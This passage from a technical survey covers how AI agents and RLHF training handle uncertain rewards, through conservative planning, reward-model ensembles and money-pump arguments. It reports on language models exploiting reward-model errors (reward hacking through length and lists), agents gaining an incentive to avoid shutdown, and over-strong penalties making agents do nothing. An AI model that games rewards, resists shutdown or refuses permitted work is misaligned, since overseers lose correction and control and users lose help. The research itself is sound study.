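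They warn that a very broad set of reward functions makes the agent overly cautious. One remedy is to assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which removes the more bizarre functions from the set. But this helped less when the true reward depended on features that the agent had not seen in training.

### Between the average and the worst case

A planner can also be less cautious by looking at a range of bad cases and not only the worst one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start from a probability distribution over reward functions, such as the one from inverse reward design. They choose the policy that maximizes

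c · (average over all functions) + (1 − c) · (average over the worst share q of functions)

The second average is the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. When q is 5%, it is the policy's average value over its worst 5% of cases. The planner is risk-neutral when c = 1 and close to maximin when c = 0 and q is tiny.

Suppose that every weight on career from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and let c = 0. With q = 20%, A's worst cases are the weights from 0 to 0.2, where it averages 19 points. C averages 41 over its own worst fifth, and N always scores 42, so the planner does nothing. With q = 50%, C scores highest, at 42.5. When q is above 75%, A scores highest. Unlike maximin, this rule gives an unlikely reward function little influence, because that function makes up only a small part of the tail. But the developer must supply the probabilities, and the two reward functions still need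 a common scale.

Brown and colleagues show that the best policy can again be found by solving a linear program over visitation frequencies. They first tried the method on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Neglecting an old machine usually costs little but is occasionally very expensive. A planner that considered only the average never replaced anything, while one that considered only the worst 1% always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Policies that weighed both gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the worst cases.

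A second test again shows how much the reference point matters. An agent watched a demonstrator cross a grid while avoiding red squares, then started from a corner the demonstrator had not visited. When the agent maximized its own reward in the worst 5% of cases, it took a shortcut through a red square, because the ordinary squares on the longer route might also have low rewards. When it maximized its advantage over the demonstrator in the worst 5% of cases, it avoided every red square. The demonstrator had never entered one, so by entering one the agent risked falling furthest behind in the cases where red was terrible. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous control problems, where a linear program is not practical.

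### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a set of reward functions that doesn't need to contain the true function or anything like it. They reason that breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, and that the right goal is probably one of them. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals may therefore also stay able to pursue the right one after the designer corrects its reward.

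They call the method attainable utility preservation. For each auxiliary reward function Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total of Rᵢ that the agent could still achieve after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · [ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

where R is the reward that the designer wrote. For example, suppose that the agent could achieve totals of 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary functions after doing nothing, and 10, 1 and 5 after knocking over a vase. The changes add up to 6 out of 20, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is about 0.2. Gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues did this partly because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and they wanted the penalty to discourage that.

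The method was tested in five small grid worlds, where an agent could, for example, push a crate into a corner from which it couldn't be retrieved, or bump into a person on the way to its goal. With 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions, the full method achieved the best possible outcome in all five, while an ordinary learner failed three. As few as five random functions were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the idea that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes with the ability to pursue others. According to *Be Considerate* (2021), later work got good results in SafeLife, a larger and more complicated environment, with a single auxiliary function generated by a neural network.

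Doing nothing is one possible baseline, and different baselines have different flaws. Comparing the world with its starting state penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of the grid worlds, an agent with this baseline stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone. Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted gives the agent an incentive to undo its own work, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls offsetting. For example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent.

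Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step, which removes the reason to put the vase back. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that offsetting is sometimes desirable. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch something should usually close it again. The paper also argues that doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance when driving a car in traffic.

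### When caution becomes inaction

In most of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could earn no more auxiliary reward. The changes in the auxiliary reward it could earn then added up to the denominator of the penalty, and the agent received 1 − λ for reaching the goal. When λ was greater than 1, this reward was negative and the agent never went to the goal.

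In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove a general version of this result. The auxiliary functions can be any scores, including ratings by other AI models. The agent maximizes U(a) − λ·Δ(a), where U is its main score and Δ(a) is the total absolute difference between the auxiliary scores for action a and for a baseline action. If there are finitely many situations and actions, and every action other than the baseline has a positive Δ, the agent always takes the baseline action when λ is large enough.

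In the job example, let the average of u1 and u2 be the main score, u1 and u2 the auxiliary scores, and N the baseline. A leads N by 13 points and has a Δ of 90, while C leads by 3 and has a Δ of 10. The agent takes A if λ is below 0.125, C if it is between 0.125 and 0.3, and N if it is higher. Most of C's Δ comes from its 8-point advantage under u1, so the agent does nothing largely because C would be an improvement. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only negative changes. If we count only losses here, C stays ahead of N until λ reaches 1.5. But the agent is then not penalized for making itself more powerful, which was one of Turner and colleagues' reasons for counting gains.

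Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so Overman and Bayati adjust it as the agent works. The developer sets a target rate α for bad outcomes. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where η is a step size and ℓ is 1 if the outcome was bad and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.09 and a good one lowers it by 0.01, so λ settles when about one outcome in ten is bad. Overman and Bayati prove that if the baseline action is always safe, the long-run rate of bad outcomes cannot exceed the target, whatever situations the agent meets.

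An experiment tested this in a text adventure where a language model could earn points by acting unethically. Five smaller models rated each action for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, because the game has no option to do nothing.

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
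| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent did about as well as it did without a penalty and committed far fewer violations. The method needs feedback on whether each outcome was bad and learns only after bad outcomes happen. Overman and Bayati say it is therefore not well suited to preventing extremely rare catastrophes.

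An agent can also avoid inaction by asking the user for permission. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, an agent may change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly allowed it to change. It uses minimax regret to decide which other features to ask about. It chose better questions than the best known shortcut did, and found them much faster than a more exhaustive search did. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers consider an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. The goal is to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

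## Reward-model ensembles in language-model training

The planners in the previous section searched sets of reward functions that a few weights or inequalities describe. A language model's reward model is a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can list all the networks that fit people's comparisons. Developers can instead train several reward models and treat them as a small sample of those networks. Each model in this reward-model ensemble scores every answer. If the scores for an answer differ a lot, the developer can lower its reward so that training reinforces it less.

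### How the members come to differ

Training the same network twice in the same way would produce the same scores, so the members of an ensemble must differ in some way. The easiest thing to vary is the random seed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained language model on the same comparisons. Each copy had a new output layer, or head, that turns the network's internal state into a score. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the head's starting values and the order of the comparisons.

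Developers can also use bootstrap resampling, which gives each member a random draw of comparisons, with repeats allowed, as large as the original dataset. Each draw leaves out about 37% of the comparisons on average, so the members differ more but each learns from less data. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because reward models trained on less performed worse.

A third option is to vary the pretraining, in which a network learns from a large collection of text before it sees any human comparisons. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported negative results with reward ensembles in 2022, and suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this idea in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed,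 and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for every size and task.

These reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons like those they were trained on, but that test did not show how differently they would steer a language model. The largest ones predicted people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they did not.

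Pretraining several large models takes a lot of compute, and so does running them all during training. Ensembles that need less compute share one network and vary only a small part of it. Some put several heads on a network whose other weights stay fixed, and others train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each member. These members share nearly everything, including the pretraining that made so much difference in Eisenstein and colleagues' test.

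### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose that the members give an answer the scores r₁, r₂, …, rₖ. Developers usually turn these into one reward in one of three ways:

- **Mean:** the average score, μ.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score.
- **Variance penalty:** μ − λσ², where σ² is the average squared distance of the scores from μ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the job example, let u1 and u2 be the scores from two reward models. A (the post abroad) has the highest mean, and N (doing nothing) has the highest minimum, so N is the choice under maximin applied to the members. With the variance penalty, the choice depends on λ. A has a mean of 55 and a variance of 45² = 2,025, because each score is 45 points from the mean. C (the hybrid job) has a mean of 45 and a variance of 25, and N has a mean of 42 and no variance. A therefore ranks first when λ is below 0.005, C when λ is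 between 0.005 and 0.12, and N when λ is above 0.12. B (part-time work at home) never ranks first, since C overtakes A before B does as λ rises.

Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, which causes a problem for rules that use the ensemble's minimum or variance. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how that model ranks the answers, but it can change which answer has the highest minimum across the ensemble. Suppose one member scores two answers at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. The minimums are 0 and 1, so the second answer wins. If we add 5 to both of the second member's scores, the minimums are 2 and 1, so the first answer wins. The variances also change, but the second answer has the higher mean in both cases. Eisenstein and colleagues address the problem by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the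 sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

### One formula behind the three rules

In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed how the three rules are related. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight toward the members with low scores. The members start with equal weights of 1/k. The adversary picks new weights qᵢ to make the average score low, but pays a price for moving away from equal weights:

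robust reward = min over q of [ Σ qᵢrᵢ + β · KL(q ‖ equal weights) ]

KL is the same divergence that appears in the RLHF objective, and β is the price per unit of it. The solution takes three steps:

1. The best weights for the adversary are proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β), so a lower score gets more weight. Written out, qᵢ = (1/k) · exp(−rᵢ/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(−rᵢ/β) over the members.
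2. The divergence is the average of log(k·qᵢ) under the new weights. Since log(k·qᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log Z, this equals −(Σ qᵢrᵢ)/β − log Z.
3. Multiplying by β and adding Σ qᵢrᵢ cancels the scores, which leaves −β log Z.

The result is

robust reward = −β · log [ average of exp(−rᵢ/β) ]

For A with β = 20, the adversary puts 98.9% of the weight on u2's score of 10 and 1.1% on u1's score of 100. The weighted average is 10.99 and the penalty is 12.65, so the robust reward is their sum, 23.64.

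When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move any weight, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, it can be expanded as

μ − σ²/(2β) + (terms that depend on the skew and the tails)

The extra terms vanish if the scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. What remains is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The table compares this Gaussian approximation with the exact formula:

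| β | λ = 1/(2β) | A, exact | A, Gaussian | C, exact | C, Gaussian | N | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0025 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 42 | A |
| 20 | 0.025 | 23.6 | 4.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 42 | C |
| 2 | 0.25 | 11.4 | −451.3 | 41.4 | 38.8 | 42 | N |

At β = 20, the Gaussian approximation gives A a score of about 4, which is lower than either member's score and so can't be a weighted average of the two. The approximation fails here because A's two scores are 90 points apart, far more than β. It still leads to almost the same choices as the exact formula, which selects A when β is above about 97, C when β is between about 3 and 97, and N below that. The approximation's thresholds are 100 and 4.2.

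Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because skew and tails are hard to estimate from a few members. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five members. Their version calculates the variance by dividing by k − 1 instead of k, the usual correction for small samples. With only two members this doubles the variance, which would lower A's score at β = 20 to −46. The exact formula has the opposite bias and tends to overestimate the reward, because a small sample often misses the worst scores.

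If the developer treats the reward as uncertain and applies Bayes' rule, with no adversary, the result is the formula's mirror image, β · log [ average of exp(r/β) ], which is never below the mean. At β = 20, it gives A a score of 86. So the caution comes from assuming that the language model will exploit the reward model's errors, not from uncertainty about the reward alone. That assumption is reasonable given what overoptimization does.

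For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues give the adversary's penalty the same weight, β, as the KL penalty in RLHF. This makes λ = 1/(2β) a default variance penalty that needs no tuning. They note that the two weights could differ, and earlier experiments suggest that they should. Coste and colleagues describe reinforcement learning runs with a KL penalty of 0.01 and a variance penalty of 0.1, where the default would be 50. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so they have not tested the default. The formula is more useful for showing what each rule assumes than for setting the penalty.

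### Early experiments

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their main ensemble had five members with 44 million each. To simulate the disagreement that is often found among human annotators, they also flipped 25% of the labels at random in half of the experiments.

In one test, researchers drew up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the models' scores eventually led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two methods reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL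 penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

Caution apparently helped by keeping the language model away from answers that some ensemble members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimized their mean reward, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. Four or five members gave most of the benefit, and ensembles still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the language model.

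This design favored ensembles. The gold model defined what was good, so the labels contained no systematic mistakes, such as tired annotators preferring longer answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used existing preference data instead and got less encouraging results. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of 64 summaries above an ordinary one. When a single reward model picked the best summary, the rate was 85.3%.

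| Ensemble of five | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining | 87.3% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Different pretraining | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.5% |

Making the ensemble members more different from one another helped more than any choice of rule for combining their scores. The plain mean was the best rule except with small reward models, where the cautious rules did slightly better.

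Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. The next table shows results for a helpful assistant trained against the smallest reward models and scored, as before, by the larger one. Each ensemble used the mean of its members' rewards.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
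| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a weak penalty, the ensemble with different pretraining did much better than the others, but its score also fell, from 1.75 to 1.22. These scores may overstate how well the ensembles did, because the larger reward model used as the judge had learned from the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they used a language model that had not seen these data as the judge.

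### Errors that every member shares

To find out what went wrong, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for patterns that the language models' outputs had developed during training. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but about half of the assistant's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors.

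The individual members rewarded these habits too, so combining them couldn't help. If every member gives an answer the same inflated score, the mean, the minimum and the robust formula all return that score, and the variance penalty is zero. The cautious rules can even favor an answer that every member overrates. Suppose two members score a good answer at 2 and 4, and both score a bad one at 2.8. The mean ranks the good answer higher, by 3 to 2.8. The minimum ranks the bad one higher, and so does the variance penalty if λ is above 0.2.

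Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a theorem that separates the errors an ensemble can remove from those it can't. They treat each member as an independent draw from the reward models that the training procedure could produce. The difference in performance between a language model trained on the mean of n members and one trained on the procedure's average reward function shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Enough members therefore solve the problem if that average is correct, but if the procedure tends to overrate long answers, adding members only makes the mean reproduce that tendency more precisely.

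The KL penalty determines how much a reward error changes the policy. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, overrating an answer by e multiplies its odds against correctly scored answers by exp(e/β). With β = 0.1, if a single reward model overrates an answer by 1, the answer's odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. If that model is one of five and the others are right, the mean overrates the answer by 0.2, and the factor is about 7. If all five make the same mistake, the factor is again about 22,000.

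Even random label noise can bias an ensemble's members in the same direction. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a fraction of the comparisons before training reward models. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily miss. As the fraction rose to 50%, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward grew from 0.16 to 0.39. A network that can't learn much from the content apparently relies on something simpler, such as length, and other networks trained on the same data are likely to do the same.

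Unlike the feasible sets discussed earlier, which include the true reward function if the model of the person is right, an ensemble contains only a handful of functions that one training procedure found. The spread of their scores shows how much the scores depend on the seed, the order of the data or the pretraining, but not what the annotators overlooked or what the comparisons failed to cover. The person's true values may lie outside the range of those scores.

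Reward models in an ensemble are especially likely to share errors on unusual answers. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves a language model toward such unfamiliar answers, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, which matters if a system reports that agreement to people as confidence.

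### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory and computation of one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this by averaging the members' weights, the numbers inside the networks, to make a single reward model. Averaging works if the members come from the same pretrained model, because fine-tuning then leaves their weights close enough that networks with weights in between are accurate too. The members can still differ in their learning rates, the order of their data and the stage of earlier training from which they start.

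Averaging weights gives results similar to averaging scores, but it is less sensitive to wrong labels. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and found that the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong ones and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. They explain this with a simplified network in which each training run either learns to use a feature of the text or doesn't. If a run learns a feature with probability p, the feature's influence is proportional to p when scores are averaged and to p² when weights are averaged. The p² arises because the network must both detect the feature and attach a weight to it, and averaging the weights scales each step by p. For example, if 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another, the first has 4.5 times the influence of the second with averaged scores and about 20 times with averaged weights.

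Quirks that only a few runs learn, such as those needed to memorize a wrong label, therefore almost disappear. But if every run learns to prefer long answers, that preference keeps its full influence, so this argument gives no reason to expect protection against shared errors.

In reinforcement learning on summaries, a language model trained with WARM beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was a language model of the same kind that had labeled the training data, so the comparison couldn't reveal mistakes in the labels. Quality, as estimated by a separate, larger reward model, still collapsed eventually, but averaging more members delayed the collapse. Going from six members to ten delayed it further but didn't raise peak quality, possibly because the four extra members were less accurate. WARM also did better than an ensemble that averaged scores,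 which had only two members because computing power was limited. WARM still did better when it also had only two members, which is the fairest comparison.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google used an improved version of WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, to train Gemma 3, a family of models with downloadable weights. The reward models were trained on human feedback. Google also used rewards for working code and correct math answers, which don't require a model of human preferences.

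A developer who uses the average gets a more robust reward model. But the average is a single function, so it doesn't show where the members disagreed, and the developer can no longer use the minimum or the variance penalty.

### Uncertainty without a full ensemble

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to estimate uncertainty with a single reward model. Hahami and colleagues describe several approaches. Bayesian last-layer methods keep the network fixed and place a probability distribution over the weights of its head. The model then produces a mean and a variance for each answer in a single pass, and because the distribution is Gaussian, the variance penalty is exact. Nicolai Dorka's 2024 method predicts several quantiles of the reward, and the language model can then optimize a low one. His method suits answers on which opinion is sharply divided, because a mean and a variance describe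 the possible rewards poorly in those cases.

Xu and colleagues (2025) build caution into the reward model itself by fine-tuning it to be pessimistic, so its ordinary score is already cautious. A different approach, from 2026, sends answers with uncertain scores to a stronger language model to judge, much as an agent might ask its user a question.

These methods need less compute than an ensemble, but they don't solve the problem of shared errors. A Bayesian head captures uncertainty only about how to use the features that the network already computes. If the network has no feature that separates a thorough answer from a long one, no distribution over the head's weights can supply one. Hahami and colleagues add that the variance has to be well calibrated, and that the usual training makes this harder because it records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label.

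Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a different construction, because it has no separate reward model. It trains the language model on the comparisons directly, using the earlier formula for the best policy, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ] + (a constant for the prompt)

Every model trained this way contains a reward function, and several of them make an ensemble. The unknown constants can differ between models, so it is risky to compare the models' scores for a single answer. The constants cancel when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so a cautious developer could use the smallest lead that any model gives the first answer over the second. Suppose one model puts the first answer ahead by 2 and another puts it behind by 1. The smallest lead is −1 for the first answer and −2 for the second. Neither answer scores higher under both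 models, so the ensemble doesn't rank them, much as a person who is torn between two options may not rank them. The developer could leave such pairs out or give them less weight.

Each member here is a complete language model, so the ensemble takes a lot of compute. A developer can instead train ordinary reward models, combine their scores cautiously and fit one DPO model to the combined scores. Hahami and colleagues also mention the pessimistic objectives that Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2025 for learning a policy directly from preferences.

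### When caution backfires

The variance penalty did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in a recent comparison. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Its summaries had a win rate of 21.0%, averaged over three runs, with an ordinary reinforcement learning method and 6.1% with the variance penalty. A second judge also rated the penalty lower, at 3.5% against 13.3%. The paper's own method, which is based on whether an answer is reliably above or below average, reached 60.0% with the first judge.

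This result is much worse than Coste and colleagues' result, though it came from a similar family of small models. It suggests that a variance penalty doesn't transfer reliably from one setup to another. In the job example, a penalty that is slightly too strong makes the assistant do nothing, and the right strength depends on the scale of the scores. If all the scores double, the variance quadruples, and λ has to be halved to keep the same choices.

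Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, make the broader claim that training a language model conservatively at first makes it exploit a reward model more later. Their conservatism is a strong pull toward the reference model during DPO, not caution about disagreement within an ensemble. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with three strengths of this pull, then continued with reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, using the mean of three reward models trained on resampled data as the reward. They measured damage by adding up how far the reward rose above accuracy, with each measured relative to its starting value. The damage was 31 with the weakest pull, 43 with the middle one and 146 with the strongest.

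This is very little evidence, because the study has only three settings, uses one family of models and reports no repeat runs. Three results would fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. For most of the training, the reward had grown less than accuracy, so the damage comes from occasional exceptions. The strength of the pull in DPO also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered.

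The explanation is also shaky. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a stronger pull makes the model's answers less varied and so easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But the measured variety was nearly the same in all three cases, and the proof in their appendix implies that a stronger pull increases variety. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with the pull, from 1.80 to 2.09, so the effect may deserve a larger study. For now, the failed variance penalty is better evidence that caution can backfire.

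### Reward models for different groups of people

The ensemble members discussed so far differ because of chance differences in training. Reward models can also differ because they represent different people, and the same formulas then mean something different.

Suppose that u1 is right for 60% of labelers and u2 for the other 40%, and that each labeler consistently picks the job that is better for them. In the pooled data, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by about 0.41. Five reward models trained with different seeds will all learn a lead close to this. Their minimum still favors A, and their variance is small, even though A is worth only 10 points to 40% of labelers. The small variance is in a sense justified, because the ensemble has estimated the pooled preference accurately, but none of its members represents the minority.

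MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, it estimates the groups from the comparisons themselves. It then looks for the policy π whose average reward is highest for the group that does worst:

max over π of [ min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] ]

As in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. Taking the minimum here protects the worst-off group, whereas in an ensemble trained with different seeds it protects the developer against a reward model that happens to overrate an answer.

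It also matters whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over answers. Coste and colleagues take the lowest score for each answer and then average, which in the job example leads to N, with 42 points. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's scores over answers first and then takes the lowest group average. Without the KL penalty, it would use the earlier maximin lottery between A and B, which gives both groups an expected 52 points. As with the two spouses earlier, half of the users may still get the job that is bad for them. Because the method protects a group's average, a group could do well overall but get poor answers on a subject that matters a great deal to it.

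Comparing groups also requires a common scale, which Bradley–Terry scores don't provide because they depend on how consistently people choose. If members of one group pick the better of two answers 95% of the time, their reward model scores it about 3 points higher. If members of another group care just as much but choose less carefully, picking the better answer 73% of the time, the difference is only about 1 point. The second group's gains and losses then look smaller than they are, which can change which group counts as worst off. Savage's objection that the group version of minimax regret ignores how many people hold each view also applies here.

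A developer who needs to deal with both kinds of difference can train several reward models for each group, average their scores within each group, and then take the minimum across groups. Taking one minimum over all the models would be a mistake. A small group provides fewer comparisons, so its reward models will disagree more and its lowest score will often be very low. The language model would then favor that group because its data are sparse, even if the group is not worse off.

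## Money pumps and sequences of choices

Suppose someone with incomplete preferences has the hybrid job C, which scores 50 under u1 and 40 under u2. A recruiter offers to swap it for B, the part-time work at home, which scores 10 and 90. The person has no preference between the two, so they may accept. The recruiter then offers to swap B for D, the worse hybrid job, which scores 45 and 30. Again they have no preference and may accept. They now have D, although they could have kept C, which is better under both functions. They would pay a fee to get C back, and then the recruiter could repeat the offers.

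Philosophers call this a money pump. Maximality permits both swaps if the person applies it to one swap at a time.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes an argument about AI that relies on such cases. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument has two premises: any agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, and sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow them. The conclusion is that these systems will act as if they maximize expected utility. If the argument is right, a capable system that starts with a set of utility functions will end up acting on only one.

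### The agent as a committee

In 2019, John Wentworth described an agent that the recruiter cannot exploit. The agent acts as a committee with one member for each utility function, and each member can veto any change that lowers its own score. The member for u1 vetoes the swap of C for B, because its score would fall from 50 to 10. As under Bewley's rule, an agent without a preference keeps what it has. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. A financial market works similarly, since a trade happens only if everyone involved agrees to it.

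The committee only needs to remember what it currently has, but it can miss gains. Suppose it starts with D and can swap D for B, then B for C. The member for u1 vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps D, even though both members would be better off with C. The model also doesn't determine what to choose when the agent starts with nothing.

Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that the members would do better to sign a contract before they know which offers will come. Suppose that the committee has C and will get one offer, which is equally likely to be A, the post abroad (100 and 10), or B. It has four possible plans:

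| Plan | Average u1 | Average u2 | Weights on u1 that make it the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 50 | 40 | none |
| Accept only A | 75 | 25 | above 0.56 |
| Accept either | 55 | 50 | 0.375 to 0.56 |
| Accept only B | 30 | 65 | below 0.375 |

With vetoes, the committee refuses both offers. Both members would do better on average if they agreed to accept either one. The agreement has to be binding, because if A arrives, the member for u2 will want its veto back. A committee that keeps the agreement acts like an agent with a single utility function that gives career a weight of, say, 0.5. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that an agent has to complete its preferences in this way to avoid dominated strategies.

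### Refusing what is worse than an option already turned down

Thornley argues that no theorem supports the first step of the argument about AI. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern them, but it also assumes completeness. Money pumps are meant to show why an agent needs complete preferences, but they work only if the agent chooses in a particular way. The person's preferences do not force them to accept either of the recruiter's swaps.

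Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Someone who swaps C for B has turned down C. D is worse than C, so they refuse the second swap and keep B.

Thornley also argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy conflicts with the agent's preferences only if the agent prefers Y to Z but Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X. An agent that foresaw this would have kept X, so the conflict never arises.

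The policy requires memory, although the agent can forget any option that is worse than another it turned down. It also makes choices depend on the past. Suppose the person takes B, the employer unexpectedly closes, and the only choice left is between D and doing nothing (N). Somebody who had never turned down C could take either, but this person turned down C and so may not take D, even though C is no longer available. If the only jobs left are D and something worse, the policy forbids both. Thornley would attribute this to the person's lack of foresight rather than their preferences, but an assistant that works for months will often lack foresight.

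### A pump that exploits caution

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. This principle rules out Thornley's policy. Once the person has B, it no longer matters that they could have kept C, so accepting D cannot be irrational. Gustafsson concludes that the mistake was the first swap, because it could lead to something worse than C but nothing better.

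This kind of caution stops the simple pump but allows another. Let D⁻ and B⁻ be versions of D and B that score one point less under both functions. The person has C and will get four offers in a row: D, D⁻, B and B⁻. Accepting any of them ends the sequence. A cautious person reasons backward:

1. At the fourth offer, they have no preference between C and B⁻, so they might take either.
2. At the third, refusing B might therefore lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything better than B. They would accept B.
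3. At the second, the choice is effectively between D⁻ and B, and they might take either.
4. At the first, refusing D might lead to D⁻ and cannot lead to anything better than D, because they expect to accept B before they could end up with C. They accept D.

The person ends up with D, although they could have kept C by refusing everything. A cautious person has no choice in this scheme, unlike in the recruiter's first one.

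An agent can avoid the money pump by planning to refuse every offer and then doing so. Gustafsson discusses this as the "Conservative Approach", which means following a plan unless one prefers to deviate from it, and grants that the pump would fail if rationality required this approach. But Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking B⁻ at the last step, because the reason not to plan on B⁻ was that B was available, and by then it no longer is.

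Thornley's policy also blocks this pump, since an agent that has turned down B will refuse B⁻ and can therefore safely refuse the earlier offers. Gustafsson's objection has less force when the agent is an AI system. Thornley points out that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction of what advanced systems will do. A developer can build a system that remembers what it has turned down. A discussion post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, questions why these arguments should leave out memory.

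### Choosing among whole plans

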